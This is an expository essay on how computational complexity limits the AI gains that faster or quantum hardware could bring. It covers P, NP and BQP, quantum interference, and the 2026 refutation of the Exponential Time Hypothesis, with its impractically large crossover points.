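# How far computational complexity limits AI gains from faster hardware

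## What is claimed for faster hardware, and the complexity classes P, NP and BQP

Computational complexity theory is the branch of computer science that studies how the time and memory a computation needs grow with the size of its input. Researchers use it to classify problems by difficulty and to compare kinds of computer, including quantum computers, which calculate with the states of quantum-mechanical systems. The theory is relevant to artificial intelligence because people have long expected major advances in hardware to produce major advances in AI. If a new kind of computer ran AI a million times faster, AI systems might do decades of research within weeks. Some of that research would go into improving AI, and the gains would compound. Complexity theory mainly addresses the first step, the speedup itself.

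### The hardware argument from 1965 to 2005

The idea of a runaway process goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good predicted an "intelligence explosion". Speed plays only a small part in this argument. Good expected the pulse rate of computers to reach about a million times that of the brain, but thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably also need the massive parallelism of the brain, which has billions of neurons working at once. Good came closest to a hardware premise in a passing remark, made without a supporting calculation, that if anyone could build a machine of ordinary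 human ability, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent.

By the late 1990s, claims about AI progress centred on hardware speed. The roboticist Hans Moravec held that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines (Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated when supercomputers would match the brain. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, put the brain's computing power between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, and calculated the dates from Moore's law, taken to mean that processor speed doubles every eighteen months. The upper figure comes from multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal. The lower one scales up Moravec's work on the retina. After supercomputers matched the brain, AIs would help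 build better AIs. Even with no progress in software, each doubling of processor speed would make an AI think twice as fast, and a few doublings would produce "weak superintelligence", a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster. Together, these two effects would produce a hardware-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate, mainly through faster or more plentiful computers.

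In *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2005) imagined scientists a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's, who would make a century of progress in an hour. The century comes from the speed alone, since a million hours is 114 years. Kurzweil's date for the "singularity", 2045, also rests largely on hardware. The research group AI Impacts reconstructed his reasoning in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*. He estimated that all living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second, and he expected a year's output of new computers to match that in the early 2030s and to be a billion times greater by the mid-2040s. AI Impacts could find no clear reason why the disruption should wait for the factor of a billion. It also noted that Kurzweil regarded hardware as "necessary but not sufficient" and expected brain research to supply the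 software in time.

In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, above the lower estimate for the brain, but that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. This is weak evidence against the simplest version of the timetable, in which brain-scale hardware is enough by itself. The machine had passed only the lower estimate, and Bostrom had warned that AI researchers might wait another decade for computers of that size.

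Quantum computers hardly figure in these claims. A note in Bostrom's paper lists them as a "maybe", and Kurzweil's book includes them among several possible successors to the silicon chip. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, Kurzweil said that AI would not need them to pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, according to The New Atlantis (2009). Their later appeal is that they seem to offer a very large speedup all at once. A million-fold speedup is twenty doublings, which would take thirty years at Bostrom's pace. If existing AI methods could use the extra computing power immediately, there would be a compute overhang, and AI could improve suddenly without any new idea about AI. Kurzweil came round to a similar view in an undated introduction to an interview about a quantum start-up (Kurzweil, in *A conversation with Michele Reilly of Turing*), which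 raises the prospect of a "massive and discontinuous change" in computing power but limits the gain to certain applications. Other people who repeat the claim tend to leave out that qualification.

### What people now say about quantum computers

In December 2026 Valery Romanyuk, a vice-rector of the Russian nuclear university MEPhI, said that a quantum computer would solve problems a million times faster, and perhaps more, according to the newspaper Взгляд, in *Проректор МИФИ* (2026). He was speaking of problems in general and did not say that AI would run faster. IBM's Darío Gil has made a stronger claim, that not even a billion linked supercomputers could do the calculations of future quantum machines; Afifi-Sabet (2026) quoted it in October in *Quote of the day by IBM's Darío Gil*.

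Experiments can seem to support such numbers. Российская газета reported in *Квантовый компьютер за 25 микросекунд решил задачу* (2026) that a Chinese quantum computer took 25 microseconds to complete a task that would take the supercomputer El Capitan 10⁴² years. The ratio of those times is about 10⁵⁴, far more than a million, but it applies only to that task and can't be used to calculate the speedup of a different program. The head of the Russian Quantum Centre replied "alas, no" when the newspaper asked whether the quantum era had begun.

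Other writers apply the claim to AI explicitly. The trade publication EE World, in *Quantum computing and AI will be a case of 1 + 1 = 3*, lists faster training of AI models as a key benefit and credits it to the "massive parallel processing" of quantum machines. That explanation is wrong, for reasons given below. The physicist Maria Spiropulu and Hartmut Neven, who leads Google's quantum computing laboratory, make a much better case. In *Quantum + AI = Quantum AI* (2026), they argue that AI with access to quantum hardware will do things that AI on ordinary hardware cannot, such as simulating molecules accurately enough to produce good training data. They have a stake in the matter (Spiropulu co-founded a quantum networking company), but they are careful about the size of the speedup. For many optimisation problems, they write, the quantum machine needs quadratically fewer steps, and only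 sometimes exponentially fewer. Their main thesis concerns new abilities on particular tasks, and it does not imply that a chatbot would run faster.

An earlier attempt to speed up AI with quantum hardware was disappointing. In 2013 Google and NASA opened a laboratory to speed up the training of machine-learning systems with a specialised quantum computer from the Canadian firm D-Wave. A year later, a paper in *Nature Physics* showed that the machine was no better at AI work than an ordinary graphics chip, according to *AI and quantum computers will be frenemies* in Hindustan Times.

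The running example here is the popular claim that, in short, a quantum computer will run AI a million times faster. Judging this claim requires knowing what kind of gain "a million times faster" could mean.

### Constant factors and growth rates

Hardware can help in two ways. Faster chips, or more of them, carry out the same steps in less time. This gain is a constant factor, so a machine with twice the speed halves the time for every input. Hardware can also reduce the number of steps. A quantum computer's advantage comes from running algorithms that an ordinary computer cannot run efficiently. On some problems those algorithms need far fewer steps, and the saving grows with the size of the problem.

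Computer scientists describe running time as a function of the input size, n, which might be the number of names to sort or the number of variables in a puzzle. Comparing every name with every other takes about n² steps, so ten times as many names require a hundred times as many steps. Trying every combination of n true-or-false variables takes 2ⁿ steps, so each extra variable doubles the number of steps.

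Suppose a computer can perform 10¹² steps in the time available, and a new one can perform 10¹⁸, a million times as many. The largest input each can handle depends on how quickly the number of steps grows with the size of the input.

| Steps for input size n | Largest n, old machine | Largest n, new machine | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10¹² | 10¹⁸ | 1,000,000 times larger |
| n² | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1,000 times larger |
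| n³ | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | about 40 | about 60 | about 20 more |

People cite the last row to argue against hardware-driven leaps. A million is roughly 2²⁰, so the million-fold faster machine can handle only about twenty more variables. A better algorithm can add more. If some method gave a quadratic speedup, cutting the 2ⁿ steps to their square root, 2^(n/2), the original budget of 10¹² steps would reach about 80 variables, more than the faster machine reaches with the old method. A method that needed only n³ steps would reach 10,000.

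The table only shows how much larger a problem becomes feasible on faster hardware. For a problem of fixed size, the growth rate doesn't affect the speedup. A reply that takes a chatbot ten seconds would take ten microseconds on a machine that performed every step a million times faster, whether the steps grow as n or as 2ⁿ. The table is therefore compatible with weak superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, such as an AI that does today's tasks a million times faster.

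The opposite mistake is to look only at growth rates. Complexity theory deliberately leaves out constant factors because it studies what happens as inputs become very large, but real inputs are limited in size. A method that takes 1,000,000 × n steps grows more slowly than one that takes n², but it is slower for every input below a million, the crossover point between the two. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* calls neglect of constant factors one of the major traps in applying the theory. It repeats a joke by the computer scientist Alan Perlis, who claimed to know, for every polynomial algorithm, an exponential one he would rather run. Careful code and specialised chips can make a program several orders of magnitude faster without changing its growth rate. Constant factors matter a good deal for quantum computers because their individual steps are slow.

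### P, NP and the worst case

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Examples include sorting a list and finding the shortest route between two points on a map. Strictly, P contains only yes-or-no problems, but other problems can usually be recast as a series of yes-or-no questions.

NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions on at most three variables each. One condition might be "A is true, or B is true, or C is false", and another might involve B, D and E. A proposed assignment can be checked by going through the list, but finding one that works can take much longer. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰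 assignments, about 10³⁰, and testing them all at 10¹⁸ a second would take some 40,000 years. A machine a million times faster would finish in fifteen days, but with twenty more variables it would also need about 40,000 years.

3-SAT is also NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. Any problem in NP can be rewritten as a 3-SAT list of conditions that is only polynomially longer, so a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would give one for all of NP. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which remains open. The 40,000 years is the time exhaustive search would take, and it is a poor guide to how much time 3-SAT itself requires. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time, was disproved in October 2026.

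Statements about these classes nearly always concern the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. Typical inputs can be far easier. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the sorting method Quicksort as a mild example. In the worst case, Quicksort takes about n² steps to sort n items, more than merge sort ever needs, but it is usually faster. The travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a list of cities, is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Researchers have nevertheless solved it exactly for as many as 85,900 cities, and for a world tour of 1,904,711 cities they found a route within 0.0474% of the best possible. Programs for satisfiability are routine tools in computer security and can handle planning problems with millions of variables and conditions. A modern solver would normally solve a 3-SAT problem with 100 variables without a noticeable delay.

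If a task is NP-complete, no method will solve every instance exactly in polynomial time unless P equals NP. AI systems seldom need to solve every instance or find an exact answer, so a proof that a task is NP-complete does not show that AI will fail at it.

### Why a quantum computer does not read out every answer

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, the quantum counterpart, can be in a superposition of the two, described by two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Amplitudes can be negative or complex. Measuring the qubit gives either 0 or 1, and the probability of each result is the squared size of its amplitude. The measurement also destroys the superposition, so measuring the qubit again reveals nothing more about the original amplitudes.

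Describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ amplitudes, one for every string of n bits. For 300 qubits that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The claim that quantum power grows exponentially with the number of qubits is true in this sense. A quantum computer can put 100 qubits into an equal superposition of all 2¹⁰⁰ assignments of a 3-SAT problem and, in one run, mark each assignment as valid or not. Calling this "massive parallel processing" leaves out that a measurement returns only one assignment, at random, with its mark. If only one assignment is valid, the chance of seeing it is about one in 10³⁰, the same as guessing an assignment and checking it on a laptop. Alexander Holevo proved in 1973 that nobody can extract more than n bits of information from n qubits, however many amplitudes describe them.

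Quantum algorithms rely on interference, in which amplitudes for the same outcome add up and those of opposite sign cancel. The smallest example uses one qubit and an operation called the Hadamard gate. The gate turns 0 into a superposition with amplitude 1/√2 for each value. It does the same to 1, except that the amplitude for 1 is negative. Applying the gate once to 0 and then measuring gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the gate is applied twice before measuring, two paths lead to 1, with amplitudes 1/2 and −1/2, which sum to zero. The two paths to 0 have amplitude 1/2 each and sum to one, so the qubit always gives 0. No sequence of fair coin tosses behaves this way, because probabilities are never negative and so cannot cancel.

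The physicist David Deutsch found a way to compute with this effect in 1985, and others later refined it. Suppose a black box computes a function f that takes one bit and returns one bit, and we want to know whether f(0) and f(1) are equal. An ordinary computer needs two queries, one for each value. A quantum computer needs only one. It applies the Hadamard gate to a 0, makes a query that flips the sign of the amplitude for every input x where f(x) = 1, and then applies the gate again. The second gate adds the two amplitudes to get the amplitude of outcome 0 and subtracts them to get the amplitude of outcome 1. A measurement then gives 0 with certainty if f(0) and f(1) are equal, and 1 if they differ. The result doesn't reveal f(0) or f(1), and the user could not have read both values at any point in the process.

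Every useful quantum algorithm has to make wrong answers cancel and right ones reinforce each other. Mathematicians know how to do this very effectively for some problems, but not for most. For search with no pattern to exploit, the best possible speedup is quadratic.

BQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time with, by convention, at most a one-in-three chance of error. Repeating the run and taking the majority answer can make that chance as small as desired. BQP contains all of P, since a quantum computer can carry out any ordinary computation. It also contains a yes-or-no form of factoring, the problem of splitting a whole number into primes. Spiropulu and Neven estimate that factoring a 2,048-bit number would take trillions of years on a classical supercomputer and hours on a quantum computer. Their evidence that ordinary computers cannot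 do much better is about fifty years of failure to find a method, which is good evidence but not proof. Most researchers doubt that factoring is NP-complete, and most doubt that BQP contains any NP-complete problem, but neither possibility has been disproved. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one, given enough time, so quantum computers cannot solve any problem that ordinary computers could not solve in principle.

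### What would decide the running example

The size of a quantum speedup depends on the problem and the size of the input, unlike the constant factor gained from a higher clock rate. A quadratic speedup, for example, reduces N steps to about the square root of N, which cuts the step count by a factor of a million at N = 10¹² and by a factor of ten at N = 100. A claim that a quantum computer is "a million times faster" may therefore be right for one problem at one size and wrong for nearly everything else the machine might do.

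The claim therefore depends on a series of questions. They are best answered in order, because an unfavorable answer to an early one can be enough to reject the claim without considering the rest.

1. What exactly is supposed to run faster: the training of a model, the running of a trained model, or some other computation whose results the AI uses?
2. Do the limits that people cite for that computation have proofs, or do they rest on conjectures, and did those conjectures survive 2026?
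3. Does the problem have structure that interference can exploit? If it does not, the speedup is at most quadratic.
4. Can the quantum computer take in the data and give out the result without losing what it gained?
5. If a theorem says that the learning task is hard, does it apply to the data that AI systems actually meet, or only to the worst case?
6. How long does each quantum step take once error correction is running, and how large must the problem be before the quantum machine reaches the crossover point?
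7. If AI did get a million times more computing power, how much more capable would it become?
8. Would the added capability speed up the next round of improvement enough to keep an intelligence explosion going?

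## Which limits are proved, which are assumed, and which fell in 2026

Most computer scientists believe that even a quantum computer can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently, but nobody has proved it. The same is true of many other limits that people cite in arguments about AI and computing power. Some of the cited limits are theorems, which no future algorithm can break as long as it runs on the kind of machine the theorem describes. Others follow from a conjecture, and often the main evidence is that able people have looked for a faster method for decades without finding one. In October 2026 AI systems found several such methods.

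### What researchers have proved about quantum computers

Besides containing P, BQP lies inside PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani proved this in the 1990s. An ordinary computer can predict what a quantum computer will output by adding up the amplitudes of all the paths that lead to each outcome. There are exponentially many paths, but the computer can work through them one at a time and keep only a running total, so it needs a lot of time but little memory. NP also lies inside PSPACE, because a computer can test every candidate solution in turn, reusing the same small amount of memory.

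Nobody has proved that P and PSPACE are different. BQP lies between them, so a proof that BQP contains anything outside P would also prove that they differ. So it is still a conjecture, though a well-supported one, that quantum computers are fundamentally more powerful than ordinary ones. Quantum algorithms provably need far fewer queries for some problems, but a query count leaves out all the other steps.

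It is also unknown whether BQP contains NP. Proving that it doesn't would also prove that P differs from NP, because if P equalled NP, all of NP would lie in P and therefore in BQP. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for settling whether P equals NP, and still listed the problem as unsolved in early December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* Even if P differs from NP, a quantum computer might still solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

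The best evidence against that possibility is the theorem that a quantum computer can reduce the number of queries in an unstructured search at most quadratically. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, also about queries, became a theorem in November 2026, as Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* reported. Neither result settles the matter for 3-SAT, because a 3-SAT algorithm can read the conditions and exploit any pattern in them.

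Such limits are hard to prove because the proof has to cover every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. In 2025 the journal *Frontiers of Computer Science* published an article that claimed to show that satisfiability requires exhaustive search, and hence that P differs from NP. Allender and Williams (2025), in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"*, objected that the argument makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms. The main theorem also contradicted a known result. Under the theorem, solving puzzles with n variables that can each take d values, and conditions that each involve two variables, would take more than d^(cn) steps for every c below 1. More than twenty years earlier, Ryan Williams had published a method that takes about d^(0.8n) steps.

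Proofs of limits have also begun to appear. On 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. It concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to evaluate a polynomial. For instance, the determinant of a matrix is easy to compute, but the permanent, which has the same formula without the minus signs, is not. This doesn't settle P versus NP, where a program may manipulate individual bits in any way. The quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson nevertheless wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. Varun Kanade of Oxford thought the results could bring researchers closer to such a proof but that they would probably need new approaches, RBC-Ukraine's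 *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reported.

A day later OpenAI published a limit that bears on AI more directly, because neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices. The schoolbook method for two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps. OpenAI proved that no exact method can get the exponent below 2.25, and its own algorithms from October come close to that figure. According to Kasanmascheff in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the theorem applies to circuits that treat the matrix entries as variables and compute every entry of the product exactly, using the four arithmetic operations. It does not cover methods that tolerate errors in the entries or work on their binary digits, and it does not limit the speed of the hardware.

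Even if P equals NP, that might not change much in practice. A method that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps is polynomial but already impractical at n = 10. In Axios' *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026), the cryptographer Nicky Mouha similarly says that almost all cryptography would become breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

### The fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

A proof that P differs from NP would rule out only polynomial-time methods for 3-SAT. A method that took n^(log n) steps would still be possible. With 1,000 variables, that is about 10³⁰ steps (taking logarithms to base 2), compared with 10³⁰¹ for exhaustive search. Researchers who wanted to know how hard a problem is needed a stronger assumption.

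In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is that for some constant δ above zero, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(δn) steps. AFP described this as the idea that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. That is too strong, because algorithms that take about 1.31ⁿ steps had existed for years. For 100 variables, they take under 10¹² steps, compared with 10³⁰ for exhaustive search. ETH allowed for algorithms that reduced the 1.31 further, as long as there was some number above 1 that none could get below.

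The hypothesis became a standard tool for showing that other problems were hard. Researchers would translate 3-SAT into another problem, so that a sufficiently fast algorithm for that problem would give a 3-SAT algorithm that ETH ruled out. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers relied on ETH, some of them in learning theory.

On 16 October 2026 a model at OpenAI and a model at Anthropic each found an algorithm that breaks it, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. The companies published within hours of each other on 26 October, and both had checked their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. OpenAI's Lean version establishes a slightly weaker running time than its paper, though one that still refutes ETH, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* noted.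 Both algorithms also count the solutions, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. The published running time is

2^O(n log log n / √(log n)).

The O in the formula stands for an unspecified constant factor. ETH concerns the fraction that multiplies n in the exponent. If the constant were 1 (with natural logarithms), that fraction would be about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.38 for 10⁸⁰ variables. It falls very slowly, but it eventually drops below any fixed δ, which is enough to refute ETH. The same bound holds for conditions of any fixed length, with a different constant for each length. It therefore also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which the exponent would approach n as the conditions got longer.

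### How Anthropic's algorithm counts solutions

The method converts the formula into a network and then shrinks it. A simple example is a formula with two conditions, "A or B" and "B or C". Five of the eight possible assignments satisfy both.

1. Divide the conditions into K groups and make each group a node. Here there are two nodes, with one condition each.
2. Join every pair of nodes with an edge, which carries the values of variables that the two groups share. Here the edge carries the value of B.
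3. Give each node a table. For each setting of the bits on its edges, the table lists how many settings of the node's remaining variables satisfy its conditions. If B is false, "A or B" leaves one possibility for A. If B is true, it leaves two. The table for "B or C" is the same.
4. For each setting of all the edge bits, multiply the matching entries from all the tables, and add up the products. Here that gives 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5.

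The total is the number of solutions. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calls the general version the clique sum, because a network that joins every node to every other is a complete graph, or clique.

So far this saves nothing, since a network with S edge bits has 2^S settings to add up. The standard way to save time is to contract the network by merging two nodes into one and summing over the bits on the edge between them. With three nodes, this amounts to multiplying matrices. In a large complete network, the tables soon become very large, because a merged node keeps all the outside edges of its members and needs an entry for every setting of them. In any merging order, some node eventually contains between a third and two thirds of the original nodes, and at least four ninths of all the edges lead out of it. Its table has at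 least 2^(4S/9) entries. Ordinary contraction therefore reduces the exponent by a constant factor at best, which would not have been enough to refute ETH.

Anthropic's algorithm gets around the obstacle by adding and subtracting terms. Each end of an edge can be treated as holding its own copy of the edge's bits, with a test that the copies agree. The algorithm takes the tests on a whole bundle of edges and rewrites their product as a sum of simpler terms, some of them negative, that equals it exactly. Each term takes little computation to contract, although different terms need different merging orders. Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm for fast matrix multiplication uses a similar idea, with extra additions and subtractions to save multiplications. The gain is small with four nodes. If each edge can take N values, Majdoddin reduces the work to about N^3.93, while every ordinary contraction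 order needs at least N⁴.

The large gain comes from recursion. After merging groups of nodes term by term, the algorithm is left with a smaller complete network, and it applies the same trick again. Each level of recursion squares the number of nodes the original network must have and divides the exponent by a constant, which is √2 for the best version in Anthropic's paper. Ten levels divide the exponent by 32, but even if the innermost network has only four nodes, the outermost must have 4¹⁰²⁴. For a network of K nodes, the saving grows as the square root of log K, which gives the √(log n) in the running time. The log log n is the overhead of a preliminary step that splits a crowded formula into many sparser ones.

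OpenAI's paper proves its best bound with a similar network method, but its main text uses a different one, which *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains with the same toy formula. Suppose we replace B in the second condition with a blend of B and C, and a number T sets the mixture. At T = 0 the blend is just B, so the formula is unchanged. At T = 1 the blend is just C, so the two conditions have no variable in common, and the computer can count the possibilities for each separately and multiply them to get 3 × 1 = 3. The total is 5 − 2T, so the computer can use its value at T = 1 and its slope, −2, to work back to the true count of 5 at T = 0. For a large formula the total is a more complicated polynomial, and the algorithm reconstructs it from several values of T at which the formula nearly splits into separate parts.

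### Crossover points beyond the size of the universe

If the constant in a running time is unspecified, we can't work out how large a problem must be for the algorithm to be useful. Dias and Lima show that if the constant in OpenAI's general bound were 2, the algorithm would beat exhaustive search beyond 10³² variables. With a constant of 3, the crossover point would be about 10¹²⁶ variables, and with 10 it would be about 10³⁵¹⁷.

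After tightening several steps of Anthropic's algorithm, Majdoddin calculated how large a problem must be before the algorithm becomes faster than the best earlier methods. In the easiest case, counting solutions when there are as many conditions as variables, the crossover comes at about 2⁴²⁰ conditions, or 10¹²⁶. Storing one condition per atom would take 10⁴⁶ observable universes, each with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates a crossover at 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number that would take about a gigabyte just to write down. Before the improvements, the figures were 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions and 2^(2.2 trillion) variables.

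OpenAI's algorithms are even further from practical use. Majdoddin puts the network version at about 2^(44 billion) conditions in the same easy case. Stefan Szeider worked out that the version in the main text is just exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2^(10.9 billion) variables, which covers every formula anyone will ever run it on.

Majdoddin proved that better engineering cannot bring these numbers down to a practical size for algorithms of Anthropic's design. To beat older methods on general 3-SAT, the algorithm can add only about one ten-thousandth of a bit to the exponent for each edge bit, because the conversion uses thousands of edge bits per variable. But every algorithm in the class, which covers all versions known so far that merge nodes in a grid pattern, adds at least 1/log₂K per edge bit on a network of K nodes. So log₂K has to be in the thousands, and there is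 no gain below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, whatever constants the designer improves.

The bound doesn't cover two kinds of method. One is OpenAI's network method, which has much better growth but constants 100 to 10,000 times too large. The other is any design that links three or more groups of nodes in a single step. If someone found a method whose required computation fell as a fixed power of K, the crossover point could drop to ordinary sizes. Majdoddin argues that three-group designs are necessary but not sufficient for a usable version of Anthropic's approach.

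The people best placed to judge were divided about how much to hope for. Williams, who had doubted ETH in public for years, told AFP that he felt vindicated and that the result opened up the possibility of much more efficient computing in an enormous variety of settings. Impagliazzo expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field, though he noted that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough. He would also have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind it. I would side with Impagliazzo on the near term, given the crossover points, but

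 Williams's hope doesn't depend on this particular algorithm.

Less famous work can matter more at realistic sizes. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (Gaspers, 2026) reduced the time for one network design problem, connecting n points by a tree with as many end points as possible, from about 1.81ⁿ steps to 1.70ⁿ. With 100 points, that is roughly 700 times fewer steps, ignoring polynomial factors. The improvement did not require refuting any well-known conjecture.

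### What survives of the older lower bounds

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) showed that most of the old results based on ETH need only a slightly smaller exponent and a different assumption. After the announcement, Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told WIRED that about 50 of his own papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*. Paturi was surprised but thought that the research built around ETH would not simply disappear, and the evidence so far supports that view.

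Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed that assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), in 1990, before ETH. It states that for every constant ε above zero, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of input length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. ETH concerned constant factors in the exponent, whereas SH concerns the power to which the input length is raised there. The new algorithms divide the exponent by something that grows more slowly than any power of n, so they do not contradict SH.

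Exhaustive search on 1,000 variables takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps. A method with exponent n^0.99 would refute SH, but it would still take about 2⁹³³ steps, too many to be useful. A method with exponent √n would take about 2³², or four billion, which a laptop could finish in seconds. SH rules out both methods for large n, but the second is the kind that would change what computers can do.

Several researchers responded to the October results by proposing a "Weak ETH", the hypothesis that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps. Brunner and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to SH. The two are equivalent because long conditions can be split into conditions on three variables with only a modest increase in length, and a formula with too many conditions can be split into a manageable number of sparser ones. The input length and the number of variables are then close enough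 that a saving in running time measured against one is also a saving measured against the other.

Old lower bounds carry over by the same arithmetic that produced them. Suppose a translation turns a 3-SAT formula of size s (variables plus conditions) into a routing problem of size s². An algorithm that solved routing problems of size N in 2^(N^0.4) steps could then be used to solve 3-SAT in 2^(s^0.8) steps, so no such algorithm exists if SH is true. The table gives some of the bounds that Brunner and colleagues list. In it, o(n) means any exponent that grows more slowly than n, and ε is any positive constant, however small.

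| Problem | Ruled out under ETH | Ruled out under SH |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network of n points with three colours | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Shortest round trip through n points in the plane | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Placing the fewest guards to watch a terrain with n corners | 2^o(n^(1/3)) | 2^(n^(1/3−ε)) |
| Choosing one point from each row of a k-by-k grid so that all are linked | 2^o(k log k) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

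In the last row, trying every choice in the grid problem takes about 2^(k log k) steps, which was essentially the best possible under ETH. That bound is lost under SH, which is too coarse to capture the factor of log k in the exponent and so doesn't rule out an algorithm that takes 2^k steps. Szeider has proposed assuming the old bound for this problem, since the new 3-SAT algorithms aren't known to break it. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* recovers several of the sharper bounds from another standard assumption, roughly that finding k mutually linked points in a large network gets much harder as k grows.

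Some of the old limits were wrong. The Cluster Editing problem is to turn a network into separate, fully linked clusters by adding or removing at most k links. Researchers had conjectured that an algorithm could do this in time subexponential in k, but others showed that this was impossible if ETH was true. ETH turned out to be false, and *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) gives such an algorithm. This took a new proof, because a faster method for 3-SAT does not automatically carry over to other problems.

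One close relative of ETH has not been refuted. This hypothesis is that no algorithm for satisfiability with conditions of unlimited length beats exhaustive search by a constant factor in the exponent, so even 2^(0.99n) steps, times a polynomial in the number of conditions, would not be enough. The October algorithms give no such saving, because breaking long conditions into short ones adds new variables, and there can be exponentially many conditions to break up. Brunner and colleagues point out that the hypothesis is still a poor replacement for ETH. Nobody has a way to reduce the number of conditions in these formulas, and without one it is difficult to transfer the bound to other problems. They also list weaker assumptions to use if this hypothesis fails too.

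### Two more hypotheses, and the lesson for hardware claims

Three weeks before ETH fell, two conjectures about much easier problems were also refuted. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Known methods took about n² steps, and the conjecture was that no algorithm could lower the exponent. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the conjecture was that no algorithm could lower its exponent below 3. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), by Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams, refuted both conjectures by lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened.

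For a list of a billion numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves less than 2 per cent of the steps, ignoring constant factors, which could easily wipe out the gain. The list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers before the exponent halved the number of steps. For shortest paths in a network of a billion points, the saving is about 1 per cent, and a very small improvement in hardware would speed up either computation by as much.

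By November 2026, the claim that 3-SAT takes exponential time had been disproved without new hardware, but no planning program runs any faster as a result. In September, someone could have used that claim to argue that faster hardware could never help AI much with planning, because planning problems contain 3-SAT. That argument has lost its premise, though its practical prediction is no worse than before. It was always weak because it rested on the worst case. It is also a mistake to argue that AI will now plan without effort because the exponential barrier has gone. In both cases, the useful questions are how large the improvement is at the problem sizes that occur and how much computation it needs.

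The fall of an assumed limit could matter soonest in cryptography, because encryption depends on particular problems staying hard at particular sizes. Impagliazzo told AFP that the ETH result was no security threat in its current form, but that extensions might require stronger encryption. Other results may be more serious. Aaronson wrote in November that he was "virtually certain" that AI companies were holding back cryptographic discoveries, Axios reported. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, several US security agencies issued a joint statement in early December on recent cryptographic advances, and the government and large technology companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography. The details were still unclear then. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to withstand quantum computers, so organisations that had planned to adopt it before those computers arrived may need it sooner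 because of new algorithms.

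## Search without structure: the quadratic limit on quantum speedups

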